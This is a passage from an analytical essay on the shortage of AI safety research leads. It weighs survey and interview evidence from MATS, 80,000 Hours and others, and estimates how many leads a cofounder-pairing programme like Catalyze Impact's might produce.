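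Catalyze's original targets covered cofounders, money, papers, new contacts and whether graduates would recommend the programme, but none counted people who had learned to lead research. Catalyze could easily ask, two years after each cohort, how many researchers each participant supervises and who chose what they are working on. For the pilot, that would be early 2027.

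## Interviews and surveys on the shortage of alignment research leads

Catalyze Impact now says that AI safety lacks founders, but employers in the field mostly say they lack people who can supervise juniors, choose good research projects or run a growing organisation. A cofounder could help with some of these shortages much more than with others.

### What employers told MATS

For a late-2025 study, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage that sustains itself. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision, so juniors have few places to gain the experience that would make them senior.

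MATS concluded that research taste is perhaps the most important missing skill and the hardest to develop. Research taste is the ability to pick promising directions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Someone with poor taste can run an experiment without mistakes and still learn nothing useful.

When hiring, these employers rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a colleague they trust, and less on credentials, interviews or publications. But some said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. If so, a two-week trial project may not show whether either person can lead, even if it shows whether the two get on.

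John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote them up. MATS calls the result a "synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study" and doesn't say how many people made each point. MATS also trains researchers for these employers, so it has some interest in finding that fellowships are a good way to spot talent.

A shortage of supervisors is different from a shortage of people with new ideas. The technical organisations mostly wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But a majority expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experiments.

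In 2024, MATS Research interviewed 31 people to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership. It found the claim only partly accurate. The shortage was mostly in mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original insight. The founders of smaller groups usually supplied plenty of ideas.

### Disagreements about what is scarce

80,000 Hours asked similar questions of 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI (*Survey results*, 2025). Staff at BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, talked to hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The table also includes Zurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

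| Source | Hardest people to find |
|---|---|
| MATS, late 2025 | Senior researchers who can supervise; people with research taste |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Chiefs of staff; people with policy experience; Mandarin speakers; European citizens who know the field |
| BlueDot | People who can lead work independently and care about AI risk |
| *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* | Senior researchers, research managers and senior operations staff |

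The 80,000 Hours list doesn't include research leads, perhaps because many of the 38 leaders work on policy. But 80,000 Hours again puts management ahead of research in its later guide to scaling organisations, citing two surveys of employers. One expert found good programme managers much harder to recruit than researchers, because fewer people want the job.

A matching programme is harder to run if managers who understand the field are as rare as people with research taste, because the organiser has no surplus of either group to draw from.

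Three years earlier, a founder had reported the opposite about operations. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) wrote that operations had been a worry before the launch of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, but that many good operations people wanted to join the field. The need may have grown since then, but the jobs also differ. A new group needs somebody to handle contracts and pay, while an organisation growing from 40 staff to 80 needs somebody who can decide how it should be run, which takes more knowledge of the field.

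Employers advertising leadership roles also seem to favour managers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) examined three years of vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 349 leadership roles, 52.4 percent called for management skills and only 8.6 percent for research skills. Zurek concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. However, the leadership category included only job titles with words such as "Chief", "Head" or "Director". It would have missed FAR.AI's advertisement for a research lead, so the 8.6 percent figure mostly reflects jobs running organisations or departments.

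Some evidence also points against a simple shortage of supervisors. In the comments on Kidd (2025), *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS says the programme was accepting only 27 percent of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 round, so quite a few people are willing to supervise. But many of them may not be good enough, and mentoring someone part-time for a few months is easier than being responsible for a permanent team.

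Kidd, who acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder, argues that the field badly needs founders. Zurek found no solid evidence for this claim. The sources that agree with Kidd are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists founders and research managers among the people the field lacks, but it reports a conversation with Kidd. 80,000 Hours says that other leaders told it similar things.

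### Which parts of the job a partner could take over

A research lead chooses directions, supervises research, manages people, raises money and keeps the organisation running. The employers' answers suggest that a partner without research taste could do only some of this work.

Choosing directions is the hardest part of a research lead's job to hand over. A good manager can ask when a failing project should stop, but someone has to judge whether its latest result is a reason to continue. In the 2024 interviews, several growing organisations told MATS Research that people with strong vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise. These organisations preferred to hire people with good soft skills and leave the vision to existing leaders. This supports dividing the job between two people, but it also suggests that the partner with taste may be difficult to run an organisation with.

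An organiser would need to recognise research taste before using it to match people. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of its summer 2026 selection, covers 393 applicants who assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors later chose which applicants to rank for a place. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher taste score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Mentors ranked 47 percent of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12 percent of those who fell below them.

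So a short test helps a little. Its scores had almost no correlation with the main score for research, technical and soft skills, which means an organiser who selects for general ability could easily miss people with taste. But the mentors were choosing juniors to train, so the test may be better or worse at identifying people who could lead.

Supervision is easier to split. Research managers set goals, keep projects moving and review drafts. According to 80,000 Hours, they need to know the research, but less deeply than the researchers do. MATS provides such managers alongside its mentors. In the winter of 2023–24, participants told MATS that research management had helped them get a median of 10 percent more done. That gain is modest, and those participants still had a mentor to judge the research.

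In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd says that Google keeps research management and people management somewhat distinct. He compares finding one person who has research experience and is also excellent at managing people to trying to hit two bullseyes. Pairing would let an organiser look for these strengths in two different people, though the manager would still need some technical background. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team said that management was its most important vacancy and was hard to fill, because it wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering and was enthusiastic about its agenda.

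A partner can help with fundraising by writing the budget, keeping in touch with donors and reassuring them that someone competent will run the organisation. That reassurance could matter a lot to some funders. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay, Ajeya Cotra, who then handled technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that seed funding for new organisations often led to complications, particularly with young and inexperienced founders. She set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain. A partner with a good record in management might help a researcher clear that bar, but can't supply a research record, which Coordinal's last application lacked.

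Operations are the easiest work to hand over, and a new group may not need a cofounder for them. Even small organisations almost always leave payroll and taxes to staff or outside consultants, according to 80,000 Hours. MATS Research found in 2024 that groups of fewer than ten rarely needed a specialist in managing people and projects, because the founders already had the necessary skills. The need became strong at around 20 staff. A manager who cofounds a group with a researcher may therefore have little to manage for the first year or two, when the group can least afford two salaries.

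### The argument over pairing

The most modest argument for pairing is that it saves a capable lead's time. Suppose a lead spends 60 percent of the week on research and supervision and the rest on money, staff and administration. If a partner takes on three quarters of that other work, the lead can spend 90 percent of the week on research and supervision. Two leads with such partners would then do as much research leadership as three without. These figures are invented, and the surveys don't include data on how leads spend their weeks. Pairing of this kind would also add capacity from existing leads rather than produce new ones, and an employee could provide much of the same benefit.

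A bolder argument, which Catalyze also made in 2023, is that new groups create jobs. That year, Hobbhahn guessed that two to twenty times as many people could contribute to AI safety as existing organisations had room for, depending on how high the bar was set, but admitted having no solid method for the estimate. New groups would also give people somewhere to learn to mentor. Hobbhahn thinks many fairly junior researchers would already mentor well, because they have managed people elsewhere or have good research instincts.

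Joint work would also produce the kind of evidence employers trust most. If Ann and Carl spend two months on a project and decide not to become cofounders, each can still tell an employer what the other is like to work with. But if nobody in the field knows Carl, his opinion of Ann's research would carry little weight, which is another reason to have an experienced researcher follow each project.

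Critics can reply that two people without research taste make a team without it, as Lazear's model implies for any skill both partners lack. Hobbhahn argues that a group doesn't need a great agenda at the start, because its members can replicate or extend other people's work for about a year and their own ideas will come. MATS Research's 2024 interviews offer some support for this. Interviewees said that people can develop taste by running many experiments and discussing them widely, but also that some people never come to lead a team.

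A reader of Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, the first announcement of its plans, objected that Hobbhahn's answer leaves out time to understand the problem more deeply before starting work. The reader thought that some organisations would do many times more good than others, mainly because of the direction they chose, and that making it easier to found one would mostly produce more groups working on popular topics. The reader also expected founders with six months of funding to avoid risky ideas and suggested guaranteeing at least two years, but still wanted the programme to go ahead.

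New groups may also take senior people from existing ones. If Ann supervises six juniors at a large laboratory and leaves to supervise six at her own, the field gains no supervision and her old team has to replace her. The loss could be serious, because teams at the large laboratories are often very flat. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had managed 18 people. A critic of Kidd's essay argued that someone who only wants the field to grow could join a large organisation and help it hire.

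Hobbhahn replies that many capable mentors at the large laboratories do little mentoring of newcomers, so their skills partly go to waste. People whose new group fails can also return to an established one, having learned something. That makes pairing more attractive for people who are not yet supervising anyone than for those who already lead a team. The same applies to managers, since someone who has run a team of 30 could join an established organisation that has been looking for a chief operating officer for months instead of founding a group of three with a stranger.

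The last objection is that a cofounder who joins after the main idea is settled may have less say than the title suggests. MATS Research found in 2024 that most small research groups formed around one researcher's ideas, and Teichman described the same pattern after the later interviews. Several former participants told MATS that they had started organisations to pursue a specific agenda.

Supporters can accept this and still argue that the researcher needs a manager. In that case, it makes more sense to start with a researcher who has an agenda and look for one suitable partner, as Columbia's climate-technology programme does for its start-ups, than to bring 30 strangers together and hope that some agree on what to study. Researchers may also find partners without any organised pairing. Around 10 percent of MATS alumni have cofounded AI safety start-ups, although the programme matches people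 with mentors, not cofounders.

### How many research leads a cohort might produce

A rough estimate shows which of these disagreements matter most. Take a cohort of 30 people. Multiply it by the share who find a partner, the share of pairs still together after two years, the share of those pairs that can do a lead's job, and the share in which nobody would have become a lead anyway. Because the first share counts people and the others count pairs, the result has to be halved:

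30 × 0.8 × ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5

In this example, 24 people form 12 pairs, of which six last two years. About 1.8 of the six can lead research, and about 0.5 would not have existed without the programme. So the field gains roughly one research lead from every two cohorts.

Entrepreneurs First reports that 80 percent of its participants find a cofounder within eight weeks. The figure of 50 percent for pairs that last two years is a guess. About a quarter of the funded start-ups in Carta's records had lost a founder by year four, but many pairs on a matching programme would probably split up before getting any funding.

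The 30 percent figure for pairs that can lead comes from a rough proxy. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors at MATS judged that 16 percent of 56 participants could found a new AI safety research organisation. If an organiser paired people from a similar group at random, 29 percent of the pairs would include at least one potential founder (1 − 0.84²). A cohort in which half the members were managers might have fewer such pairs.

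For the last factor, participants in Ambitious Impact's Founding to Give programme typically thought they had a 65 to 75 percent chance of founding something without the programme, which implies that about 30 percent would not have. The MATS figures provide a crude check. If the 10 percent of alumni who cofounded a start-up all came from the 16 percent whom mentors would have judged able to found one, then six in every 16 able people, or 38 percent, had not done so. Some of those six will have become leads inside existing organisations, so the share who would not have led anyway is probably lower than 38 percent.

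The table shows what happens when one factor changes and the others stay at their middle values. The ranges are assumptions, and they are wider where the evidence is weaker.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Extra leads per cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who find a partner | 50% | 80% | 85% | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Pairs still together after two years | 30% | 50% | 75% | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Pairs that can do a lead's job | 5% | 30% | 60% | 0.1 to 1.1 |
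| Pairs in which nobody would have led anyway | 15% | 30% | 60% | 0.3 to 1.1 |

The estimate ranges from one extra lead per 60 or so cohorts, if every factor is at its low value, to more than three per cohort, if every factor is at its high value. A cohort of 60 people would double the yield only if the organiser could find twice as many good researchers, which seems unlikely because they are scarce.

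The share of pairs that can lead matters most, changing the result about twelvefold. The number of participants who find a partner changes it by less than a factor of two, though a programme would find that number easiest to advertise. An organiser should therefore spend more effort on finding people with research taste than on making sure everybody leaves with a cofounder.

There is no data on how often two people who could not lead separately can lead together. The proxy from MATS doesn't measure this, because the mentors assessed people one at a time. This frequency also affects the last factor. If all of the 1.8 capable pairs include somebody who could have led alone, and 80 percent of those people would have done so anyway, the programme adds about 0.4 leads. If all of those pairs consist of two people who could never have led separately, it adds the full 1.8.
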